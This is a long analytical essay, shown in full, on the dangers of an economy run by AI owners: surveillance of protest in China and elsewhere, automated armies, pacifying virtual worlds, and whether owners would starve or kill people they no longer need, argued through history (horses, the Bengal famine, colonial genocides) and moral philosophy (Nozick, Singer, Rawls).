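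Convicts have some protections that Jacob lacks. A court has tried them, most know when their sentence ends, and they can appeal. Jacob has committed no offence, and nobody has set a date for his release. The robots' lies make his position worse. If they told him that a rule kept him out of the next zone, he could ask who made it and argue that it was unfair. Instead they blame a rabid dog, so he doesn't know there is a decision to challenge. By Pettit's standard, the lies are themselves interference, even if the robots tell them politely.

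People who are free to move can escape a violent partner or a corrupt official, and a place that treats its people badly risks losing them. The residents of the cubes have lost this protection. They can also talk only to people within walking distance, and they eat in assigned seats. Workers and voters have usually gained influence by joining with people elsewhere, but the authorities could easily isolate a movement that existed in only one cube. In Brain's story, Jacob learns of a way out only when two visitors come to tell him about the Australia Project.

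Jacob's room-mate, Burt, is impatient with his complaints and points out that when Jacob's family had a swimming pool, billions of people were living on a dollar or two a day and had no way out either. He has a point, because visa rules still keep many poor people in countries where they cannot earn a decent living, and the residents of the cubes probably eat better than those people do. This is a good reason to object to how rich countries treat poor people now, but it does not justify the cubes. It also suggests that owners could tolerate such places without being unusually cruel, because comfortable people seldom think about poor people they never see.

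### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance can prevent revolt comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with purchases of facial recognition by local police and other security agencies, which they found in a database of almost three million government contracts. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

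Unrest led the police to buy more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most facial recognition technology where there is the most unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that the technology causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control. When people protest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether unrest also breaks out in a particular prefecture. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours unrest should have less effect where police already have more of the technology.

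An extra standard deviation of facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and having more cameras as well reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce it. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that prefectures with more facial recognition were not calmer simply because they were better run.

The estimate of a quarter is rough, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather was random, prefectures did not buy the technology at random. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But their data end in 2020, before governments had language models that could read everyone's messages, so the results may understate what surveillance can do now.

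*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion by mapping surveillance cameras in China from 8.2 million street-view images and comparing the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres and may have moved some of it a little further away. The proposed explanation is that facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and stop them before many people join.

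Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. A ruler who could do the same work with AI would depend on far fewer people who might take bribes, leak secrets or sympathise with the opposition.

### Sales abroad

Police contracts also helped the companies. Those that won a contract in a place with recent unrest released about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

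Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China that year. They found no such pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

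Among autocracies and weak democracies, only one of the 21 that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With only 44 countries, that gap could easily be due to chance. Governments that buy surveillance AI in a crisis also tend to buy weapons and weaken elections, so Beraja and colleagues treat these as parts of one effort to keep control and do not conclude that the AI caused the others.

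### Watching protesters in democracies

Police in democracies have started using facial recognition on protesters too. London police first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, during a march by opponents of immigration, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). In Delhi, police cameras identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records at a well-known protest site, according to OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026). In Minneapolis, American immigration and FBI agents combined facial recognition with social media monitoring and data analysis, according to Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*.

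Many people think such systems are worth having. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* mentions a report by Indian police that facial recognition helped them identify 3,000 missing children in four days. It also reports that police in South Wales scanned more than 50,000 faces at public gatherings in 2019 and identified nine people to arrest.

People may stay away from protests if they expect the police to keep a record of them. Someone with an old conviction has the same right to protest as anyone else. Fewer protests also harm people who never protest, including those who might accept surveillance because they have nothing to hide, since they benefit when others win better schools or lower rents. Rulers can lose useful information too. Beraja and colleagues note that some researchers think reports of local unrest help China's central government find out what local officials are doing.

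Courts can still limit this kind of surveillance. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reports that police vans scanned crowds with 360-degree cameras during mass protests by young Indians over leaked exam papers. Activists are now contesting the practice, and one case is before the Delhi High Court. People who cannot rely on their courts may leave the country, but even that might not protect them. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) argue in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* that AI is helping governments pursue their critics abroad.

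### Soldiers who might refuse

Machines have begun to patrol as well as watch. In Hong Kong, drones with infrared cameras look for people smoking illegally, and HRF worries that the authorities could add facial recognition to track protesters. But a government still needs willing people to clear protesters from a square.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, describes two ways in which needing human soldiers and police restrains governments. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. If a government badly harms the communities they come from, they may also stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. This protection sometimes fails. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing,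 but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

Even dictators have to rely on other people, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, but robots built for total loyalty could suppress an uprising without human help. If that happened, the threat of revolt that once helped people win the vote would lose most of its force.

No government has such an army yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a report to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. This was one of the first documented cases of weapons selecting human targets without direct human control. Policing a city is much harder, because a machine has to search buildings, make arrests and tell a protester from a passer-by.

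Governments might automate their armies without planning to use them at home. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military leaders to replace human operators because machines are faster and possibly cheaper, and because holding back while rivals automate could look irresponsible. Even if a general did this only to win a foreign war, the government would end up with an army that could not refuse to fire on its own citizens. The paper suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons. It also raises the question of whether military AI could allow for disobedience, as human soldiers do. Designers could try to build robots that refused to attack civilians, but this would protect people only if the owners could not change the software.

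Owners would have reason to worry about an automated army, because a hidden software flaw, a disloyal engineer or a cyberattack could give someone else control of all of it. Taking over an army of human soldiers is much harder because each has a separate mind. Some owners might therefore keep human officers in charge. But a few hundred well-paid technicians would be easier to select, watch and reward than a hundred thousand conscripts, and they might never see the people they were hurting.

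### Virtual worlds

Owners would need little force if hardly anyone wanted to rebel. Carvalho expects AI to create almost limitless virtual worlds that "distract and pacify" people. Users could ask for a film in which they play the main character, or design an artificial partner. He thinks a large share of humanity would choose these worlds because they would be so much more attractive than real life. He compares them to soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

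The evidence for this is thin. Carvalho's only figure is that American teenagers spend about 4.8 hours a day on social media, which doesn't show whether social media makes them politically passive. Other research suggests the opposite. Beraja and colleagues mention several studies in which social media and other communication technologies helped protest movements and populist parties. In 2026, young Indians protested in large numbers about leaked exam papers despite having plenty of online entertainment.

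Carvalho would reply that social media now holds people's attention with hateful content, whereas people in a personalised world would be on their own and have nobody to be angry with. That is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen to a whole population. Even Brain's story does not rely on entertainment to keep people passive. Jacob calls television the world's best pacifier, yet he keeps saying that there must be a way out, and cameras and robots make riots impossible.

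### Whether contented people are harmed

If the virtual worlds did work, some people would ask what was wrong with them. A woman who spends her days in a world she loves and never wishes for anything else does not seem like a victim.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to this kind of argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could make people believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They could choose their experiences in advance. Nozick thought we would still have three good reasons to stay out. We want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, we want to be a certain kind of person, and we want contact with a reality that people have not made. If he is right, experiences are not all that matters, and a life can go badly in ways that the person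 living it never feels.

People might refuse simply because they prefer the life they know. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. He reported in 2010 that about half chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and most chose to stay when told they were really in prison. Many people may therefore care less about reality than Nozick supposed. The prison result supports Carvalho's prediction, because someone who lived in one of Brain's cubes would have good reason to prefer the machine.

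But nobody in Nozick's example gains power by keeping people in the tank, and those who refuse can go on with their ordinary lives. The owners would offer a virtual world to people whose real lives they had made worse, and would benefit whenever someone stopped complaining. Even someone who would gladly use Nozick's machine could object to this, just as a patient who wants a sedative can object to a nurse giving it to stop complaints about the ward.

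Some people would still choose a virtual world if they knew why the owners had built it and had a decent home and a vote outside it. It would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them. But people who did not know the owners' reasons could not make that choice, and they would also be less able to protect themselves. If the owners closed the clinic in the contented woman's district, she might not notice until she fell ill, and by then she might not know any of her neighbours well enough to organise a protest.

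## Killed or left to die

The woman in the virtual world might die because the owners had closed her clinic, even though nobody wished her harm. Owners could cause deaths on a much larger scale in three ways. They could order machines to kill people. They could stop the payments, grain or medicine that people had come to depend on. Or they could take over land, food and energy for more profitable uses without considering the people who needed them.

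Killing people and leaving them to die need separate explanations. Few people would order a massacre without a powerful motive, but an official might cut a food budget just to save money, and an owner could outbid a village for its water without knowing the village existed.

### From welfare to walls to killing

In *Four Futures*, Frase describes exterminism, a society where resources are scarce and an elite controls the machines. He took the word from the historian E. P. Thompson, who had used it for a different danger during the Cold War. Frase's argument that such an elite could deliberately kill people has four steps, starting with fear.

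1. The elite no longer needs the poor, but the poor could still seize its property, so it fears them.
2. It can buy them off with welfare payments. These use up scarce resources and encourage the poor to demand more, so the fear returns.
3. It can retreat behind walls. The poor are still outside, and one day the guards may fail to hold them back.
4. Killing the poor would end the threat permanently, and the elite would lose no workers it needed.

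Frase's evidence for the second step is the high point of the welfare state, when employers began to fear for their profits and their control of the workplace. Those employers fought unions and lobbied for lower taxes and benefits, which is far less extreme than killing people. But they still needed workers, so their restraint is weak evidence of how owners would act if they didn't.

Owners who could wall themselves off from the poor would not necessarily go on to kill them. Machines that could kill billions of people could also guard a wall, so the owners best able to carry out a massacre would have the least to fear from the people outside. Owners would be most tempted to kill if they trusted their machines to win a war now but not to guard the wall forever. If the poor had a 1 per cent chance of breaking through each year, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a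 century, which might matter to an owner who hoped to live for several centuries. But an attempt at extermination could fail, or turn other owners against whoever started it.

Green (2018), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage from the book that grew out of Frase's essay. Frase writes that once the killing was over, the survivors could dismantle their drones and live in equality and abundance. He adds that, as an American of European descent, he has some idea of what this would be like, because he is the beneficiary of a genocide. If he is right, the owners might not suffer guilt or social collapse afterward, and their grandchildren might be kind people.

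### Better uses for a field

Carvalho writes that once machines can supply what the elite wants using less energy than people do, the elite "might see no reason for the masses to exist". The elite would not have to fear the masses to reach this view. Carvalho presents this as part of a deliberate worst case.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8.2 billion people need roughly 0.8 trillion watts in food, compared with the 20 trillion watts or so that the world uses for everything else. Food takes up a much larger share of land than of energy, with farms and pasture covering almost half of the world's habitable land. An owner who wanted fields for solar panels would therefore have a reason to take land away from food production.

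But efficiency alone is only a reason not to employ people. A retired teacher produces nothing for the market, but her family does not consider feeding her a waste of energy. Carvalho's claim gives owners a reason to get rid of people only if the owners already value people solely for their output, or badly want the land those people live on.

People could also lose their food through ordinary buying and selling. Suppose a hectare of maize feeds ten people, who together can afford to pay the landlord $1,000 a year. An owner offers $3,000 to cover the hectare with solar panels, and the landlord accepts. The ten people then look for food elsewhere and push up its price there. If this happened on enough hectares, people would starve, even though each landlord had only accepted a higher offer.

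Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a scenario from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which the richest people use technology to give themselves superhuman intelligence and become vastly more productive than everyone else. They then take a growing share of scarce resources, which leaves most people with too little to live on. Korinek thinks the same progress could make everyone better off, but he thinks governments lack the political will to share the gains.

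### What happened to the horses

In a 1983 chapter reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Farmers could have delayed buying tractors by feeding their horses fewer oats, he wrote, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and horses need some food to survive. Wage cuts can delay automation in the same way, but only up to a limit.

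For decades, horses had seemed safe from being replaced by machines. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches, according to a passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Trains took over long journeys but created more short ones, from the station to the customer's door. Petrol engines then improved until they could do nearly all of a horse's jobs.

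The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why horses' relative advantages did not save them. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. But if that freight earns 50 cents and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Horses lost their jobs even though the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

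Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that the United States used 93 million acres of cropland to feed its horses and mules in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. This fits the fear that the owners of an AI-run economy would want the land that now feeds workers.

The way the horses disappeared fits Frase's argument less well. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent. The share rose later but never reached half. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor. The population fell mainly because breeders bred too few foals to replace the animals that died. By about 1931 they were producing half the foals needed to keep numbers steady, and the average animal's age rose from about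 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

A human population could shrink in this way without anyone being killed. If people freely chose to have few children and lived comfortably into old age, nobody would have wronged them. Horses had no such choice, because their owners decided which animals would breed. In 1920 American farms had more than 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions. If the owners of an AI-run economy supported only childless people, or made sterilisation a condition of an allowance, they would be controlling human reproduction much as horse owners controlled breeding.

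Leontief recognized that the comparison between workers and horses fails because people can vote. He wrote that if horces could have voted and joined the Republicans or the Democrats, the outcome would have been very different. In his example, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. He expected people to use their votes to win shorter working hours and income support.

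### Bengal in 1943

People can starve in a place that has food. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, explains famine through entitlements, the legal and economic means by which a person can get food. A farmer may grow food, a barber may buy it with what he earns, and a pensioner may receive it from the state. If the price of rice doubles while the price of a haircut stays the same, the barber can starve even after a normal harvest.

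Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. He calculates that the rice supply that year was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years but 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. The supply of rice and wheat per person was still about 9 per cent higher than in 1941.

Meanwhile, the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. A rupee that had bought about six pounds of rice now bought just over two. In Dacca, the price reportedly reached 105 rupees that October. Labourers paid in cash and fishermen who sold their catch to buy grain were in great danger. Sharecroppers, tenants who kept part of the crop they grew, were often just as poor but safer, because they could eat their share.

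The authorities protected the people they needed for the war. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers in and around Calcutta and to their families. When the government resumed buying rice for the city at market prices in March 1943, rural prices rose sharply. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta, where at least 100,000 destitute people were living by October. The government then passed an ordinance to remove them.

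Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010) disputes Sen's account of the harvest. Even in normal years Bengal produced less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or equivalent, so a modest shortfall was dangerous. Officials blamed hoarders, but their searches found little hidden rice. Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was real but that Bengal could have managed it in peacetime, and he calls the famine "the product of wartime priorities". The war cabinet in London refused to divert enough ships to carry grain. In July it offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and only a token 50,000 tons of Australian wheat.

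Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, tried to persuade his colleagues that a starving India would be less useful in the war, but he did not convince them. He wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right to think the starvation of "under-fed Bengalis" less serious than that of "sturdy Greeks", at least for the war effort, but he thought Churchill made too little allowance for Britain's responsibility to its empire.

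Sen and Ó Gráda disagree about how much rice there was, but on either account people in power could have fed more of the hungry but instead put other uses first. Whether people ate depended on whether they were needed. The famine does not show that anyone wanted Bengalis dead, and it is weak evidence of how rulers would act if they had plenty of everything and no war to fight.

Wealth alone may not keep people fed. Sen argues that rich countries avoid famine because of social security, without which many of their unemployed could not buy enough to eat. He also argues that famines are unlikely in democracies, where newspapers can report hunger and voters can punish ministers for it. During the 1943 famine, Bengalis had no vote on Britain's war cabinet, and censors hid much of the early damage. Ó Gráda cites research by Besley and Burgess, who found that Indian states gave more generous disaster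 relief where newspapers had more readers and politicians faced more electoral pressure. People who lost their wages would therefore be in most danger if they had already lost the vote and a free press.

### Settlers who wanted land but not labour

Carvalho compares his worst case with the fate of indigenous societies under colonialism, but mostly as an example of lost skills and broken communities. He also cites a 2006 article by the historian Patrick Wolfe that deals more directly with killing. Wolfe contrasts enslaved Black people in the United States, who made their owners richer by working and having children, with Native Americans, whose presence limited settlers' access to land. Settlers therefore had an economic reason to want more enslaved people and fewer Native Americans.

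British colonists in Tasmania wanted the grasslands for sheep and had convicts to do much of their work. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. After three decades of violence and disease, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. When it brought them back in 1847, only 47 were left. Others survived elsewhere, and their descendants live in Tasmania today.

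California is a less clear case because killing coexisted with demand for Native people's labour. The state's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 between the 1840s and the 1870s. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but settlers, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,000 people, according to the historian Benjamin Madley. Public money funded many of their expeditions. Californian law also let settlers force Native people to work.

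In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops in 1904 to shoot Herero people or drive them into the desert. The colony's governor had opposed destroying the Herero, partly because settlers needed them as herders and labourers. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, for several reasons. Soldiers then sent survivors to labour camps, where many more died. The need for workers gave opponents of the killing an argument, but it did not save most of the Herero.

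These cases show that people have repeatedly destroyed societies whose land they wanted, and that many of those responsible prospered. The cases can't show how much the low value of indigenous labour contributed, because disease also killed enormous numbers of people whom colonists wanted as workers, as in Spanish Mexico, and racism made killing easier everywhere. The owners of an automated economy might share a language, a religion and even relatives with the people they no longer needed. That could restrain them, though owners who never met ordinary people might see them much as settlers saw the people beyond the frontier.

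### When governments commit mass killing

Research on modern states gives some support to both fear and greed as motives. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, in *"Draining the Sea"* (2004), found that governments fighting guerrillas were much more likely to kill civilians on a huge scale when the guerrillas had strong local support or posed a serious military threat. In Oman, a dangerous rebellion led the government to build schools and clinics, but these findings suggest that a government that fears its people may kill them instead, or do both.

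*Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), by the economists Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, describes the closest situation to this one. In their model, a group in power can kill members of another group to avoid sharing the country's wealth with them later, but it loses whatever the victims would have produced. Mass killing is therefore most likely where natural resources are valuable and labour is not very productive. Their data on countries and ethnic groups fit the prediction about natural resources, specifically oil, gas and diamonds. An economy in which machines did all the work would be an extreme case of the same conditions, since the rulers would lose no output by killing people.

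Still, most governments with oil and poor workers never commit mass killing. Barbara Harff (2003) found that 35 of 126 civil wars and government collapses between 1955 and 1997 led to genocide or the mass murder of political opponents. The danger was greater under autocrats, where such killing had happened before, and where the elite held an ideology that excluded part of the population. She did not list economic uselessness alone as a risk factor.

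Past mass killings also targeted part of the population, such as an ethnic group, a class or a rebellious region, and the killers still needed everyone else to farm, fight and pay taxes. No government has tried to kill nearly everyone. We can use the research to identify conditions that would make an attempt more likely, but not to estimate how likely one is or how many human killers it would need. Valentino has argued elsewhere that a small committed force can carry out mass killing if everyone else stays passive. Automated weapons could reduce that force to a few people giving orders.

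### What it would cost to keep everyone alive

The main objection is that owners would gain little by killing people or letting them die. Giving 10 dollars a day to each of 8.2 billion people would cost about 30 trillion dollars a year, about a quarter of today's world output of roughly 120 trillion dollars.

| Size of the world economy | Annual output | Share needed for $10 a day each | Share needed for $100 a day each |
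|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $120 trillion | 25% | 250% |
| Ten times larger | $1,200 trillion | 2.5% | 25% |
| A hundred times larger | $12,000 trillion | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Today, giving everyone 10 dollars a day would be a heavy burden, though most people support themselves and would not need it. In an economy ten times larger, it would take a slightly bigger share of output than the 2 per cent or so that Americans give to charity. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would take less than the third of 1 per cent of national income that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. Owners would only need to be about as generous as people already are to provide it.

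The owners would not all have to agree to support everyone else. If 400 owners equally shared the income from an economy a hundred times the size of today's, each would receive 30 trillion dollars a year, enough for one owner to support all of humanity. Ten could do it by each giving a tenth of their income. Some of the 400 would probably be religious, want to be admired, or have cousins living on public support. Any of these owners would have more reason to care than the farmers who kept their old horses out of affection.

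Disagreement among owners could also be dangerous. One willing owner might be able to feed everyone, but another could still start a massacre if the rest would not risk a war to stop it. Generous owners would need to control enough machines to protect people as well as feed them.

### Why cheap support might still not come

The table gives the cost of support in money, but people need food, water and somewhere to live. If land became scarce, its price could rise along with output, and 10 dollars a day would buy less and less. Solar panels on roughly 1 per cent of the world's land could supply all the energy people use today. An economy that used a hundred times as much energy would need panels on all of the land, unless it used other sources or built its power stations at sea or in space. Growth might therefore make the land under a village extremely valuable, even if it also made support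 look cheap.

Better technology could ease this conflict by producing food on much less land. Owners might also stop expanding before they had taken everyone's land. Frase's exterminism depends on scarcity, and he expects welfare to work better when resources are less scarce. The danger of losing land to the machines seems greatest if owners want endless growth on a planet of fixed size.

If its economy were growing fast, an elite would have little competitive reason to refuse to support ordinary people. Suppose two rival economies double in size each year by reinvesting everything they produce. One then starts spending a fixed sum on its people each year, equal to 2.5 per cent of its first year's output. It falls behind, but never by more than 2.5 per cent, because the cost soon becomes a tiny part of a much larger economy. A gap that small would decide few wars. The disadvantage would be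 serious only if growth were slow, or if supporting people took up land that the rival was using for power stations and weapons.

Fear could matter more than cost. An owner who expected a revolt might want to be rid of the population even if it were cheap to feed. Welfare could calm the population, as in Oman, but Frase may be right that some owners would see every new demand as a step towards seizing their property.

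People often fail to do good things that would cost them very little. Giving 3 dollars a day to everyone who now lives on less than that would cost under 900 billion dollars a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, yet governments and rich individuals have not done it. Corruption and war would make the money hard to deliver, and aid has saved many millions of lives. But owners who were fairly generous on average might still leave out whole regions that they disliked or had forgotten.

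### What the victims would lose

For most people, death is bad mainly because of the life it takes away. A girl of ten who starved might lose seventy years of friendships, work, music and children of her own. Few people accept the ancient philosopher Epicurus's argument that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist when it comes, since it would imply that a painless murder does not harm its victim. Starvation would also cause weeks of pain, and parents would watch their children die first.

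Killing people also violates their rights, however good or bad their lives are. A lonely old man with a year to live has the same right not to be murdered as the girl. Under exterminism, the owners would treat both as obstacles, though neither had done anything to deserve punishment. If the owners killed people out of fear of revolt, most of the victims would never have planned one.

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would die with the victims, because most are spoken in small communities and a few thousand owning families would keep only a handful in use. Recordings would preserve wedding songs, but nobody would use them at weddings. Billions of family lines would also end. The owners would certainly wrong the parents and grandparents who hoped for descendants, though it is doubtful that they would wrong the descendants themselves, since people who are never born can't miss being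 born.

If the descendants of the gentle survivors Frase pictures refilled the world with happy people, someone who cared only about total happiness over thousands of years might count the killing as a brief loss. Most people would reject that way of counting because it lets one person's happiness make up for another's murder. Even someone who accepted it would struggle to justify the killing, since an economy a hundred times larger than today's could feed the victims and still fill the world with happy people.

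### Letting people die at almost no cost

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die. The philosopher Philippa Foot observed that failing to send food to starving people abroad seems less bad than sending them poisoned food. On this view, owners who stopped paying for other people's food would do something wrong, but less wrong than mass murder.

James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 by imagining two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Critics answer that Jones seems so wicked because he wanted the boy dead, which makes the case a weaker guide to judging someone who is merely indifferent.

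Indifference is easier to excuse when helping requires a large sacrifice. Few people think a nurse must give every spare hour and dollar to strangers, because she would have no life of her own. The British war cabinet could at least say that it needed its ships to fight Japan and Germany. Owners who could save everyone for 0.25 per cent of output would have no such excuse. Peter Singer, writing in 1971 about refugees from East Bengal, argued that a man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must pull the child out, even if he muddies his clothes, and the owners would be making an even smaller sacrifice than that.

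Many owners would also have helped to create the danger by buying the fields, automating the jobs and encouraging people to rely on an allowance. A person who persuades a neighbour to sell her boat and then leaves her on an island has done more than fail to help. If owners also posted machines on the roads to stop starving people from reaching food, they would be slowly killing those people, not just letting them die. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, already counts depriving people of food and medicine as extermination if the aim is to destroy part of a population.

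Robert Nozick defended private property more strictly than almost any other modern philosopher, yet even he held that ownership must not leave other people worse off than they would have been if the thing had stayed unowned. For example, he wrote that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. Owners who held nearly all the fertile land and let everyone else starve would fail that test, even if they argued that they had acquired the food fairly and that nobody else had a right to it.

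The least blameworthy owners would be those who had never bought land in a starving region, employed anyone there or blocked a road. Like the man beside the pond, they would still be letting people die whom they could save. The fact that 399 others could also have paid would not excuse them, because each owner could have saved everyone alone and would have known that the others were doing nothing.

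## Comparing the outcomes and asking whether they could be undone

The table ranks four possible futures by welfare (how well people's lives go for them), freedom, equality and how far they could be undone later, from 1 for the least bad to 4 for the worst. The last measure matters because people whom the owners kept powerless might one day get a vote, but nobody could make amends to people who had starved. The rankings assume that each future lasts for the rest of people's lives.

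| | Welfare | Freedom | Equality | What remains possible later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure allowance without power | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Food and shelter in an enclosed place | 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Forced labour | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Death of nearly everyone but the owners | 3 or 4 | 4 | 1 or 4 | 4 |

The allowance does best on most measures, and hardly anyone would give it up for one of the other three outcomes. Killing everyone but the owners would create the most equal society of the four if only the living count, because Frase's survivors could live as equals afterwards. But few people who care about equality would want to leave out the victims, and once they are counted, no outcome could be more unequal.

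In the last column, forced workers rank above the residents of Brain's cubes because, until robots can do their jobs, they can withhold their labor. The residents are probably healthier and have more time to plan, but they have nothing to bargain with. Anyone who thinks guards would crush any strike might reverse this order.

### Forced labour for life, or death

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives both genocide and permanent enslavement as examples of "terminal" harms, from which the victims cannot recover. That puts them in the same class without ranking their severity.

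A woman of 30 could expect to live another 40 years. We can score each of those years on a scale where 0 is no better for her than being dead and 10 is a very good year. If a year of forced labour scores 1, she would lose 40 points by dying now. If it scores −2, the 40 years total −80, which on this scale is worse for her than death. A bored footman with a warm room probably scores above zero, while a woman in forced prostitution may score far below it.

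Most people enslaved in the Americas tried to stay alive, and many risked a great deal to escape or to protect their children. This suggests that they found their lives worth living, though fear of death, religious belief and love of family can also keep a miserable person alive. Some thought death was better than slavery. In 1856 Margaret Garner, who had escaped from Kentucky, killed her two-year-old daughter when slave catchers surrounded her, because she did not want the child returned to slavery.

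Enslaved people could also hope to be freed, as a child born into slavery in Georgia in 1845 was at 20. Workers whose owners could never lose power would have much less hope of this, so historical examples may make lifelong forced labour look more bearable than it would be.

Most forms of forced labour are probably less bad than death, but the cruellest are probably worse. That would not justify an owner killing workers "for their own good", because the judgment is the workers' to make and because a worker who is still alive can be rescued.

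### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's basic rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. They therefore cannot choose rules that favour themselves. Carvalho applies the idea to his worst case. He compares the lives of the elite and of everyone else to Elysium and Hades, the paradise and the underworld of Greek myth, and writes that behind the veil "nobody would choose this kind of outcome."

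Suppose there is one owner for every million people, or about 8,200 worldwide. If the economy were a hundred times its present size and the owners kept nearly all the income, each would receive about $1.5 trillion a year. A person behind the veil would then have an expected income of about $1.5 million a year. But hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed $50,000 a year for this gamble, because they would have a 999,999 in a million chance of ending up destitute.

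The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume they are equally likely to be anyone, and therefore choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls replied that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities. Since they were choosing once, for their whole lives, he thought they should make the worst position as good as possible. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

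| Society, for every million people | Average welfare | Welfare of the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| A poorer democracy: everyone at 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Well-fed dependants: one owner at 100, everyone else at 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Dependants with a forgotten district: one owner at 100, 10,000 people at 5, everyone else at 70 | 69.35 | 5 |
| Carvalho's underworld: one owner at 100, everyone else at 5 | 5 | 5 |

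Both methods put the democracy far ahead of the underworld. The owner hardly affects the average and would need a welfare score of about 55 million to raise it to 60. So Carvalho is right about the case he describes.

The methods rank the forgotten district and the democracy differently. Harsanyi's chooser would prefer the forgotten district, because 99 per cent of people gain 10 points and only 1 per cent lose 55. A chooser who cared most about the worst off would prefer the democracy.

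If only welfare matters, the two methods agree again and rank the society of well-fed dependants above the democracy, because even its worst-off person scores 70. But Rawls also held that everyone must have equal basic liberties, including political ones, and that people in a reasonably rich society should not trade them for a higher income. He would therefore reject this society.

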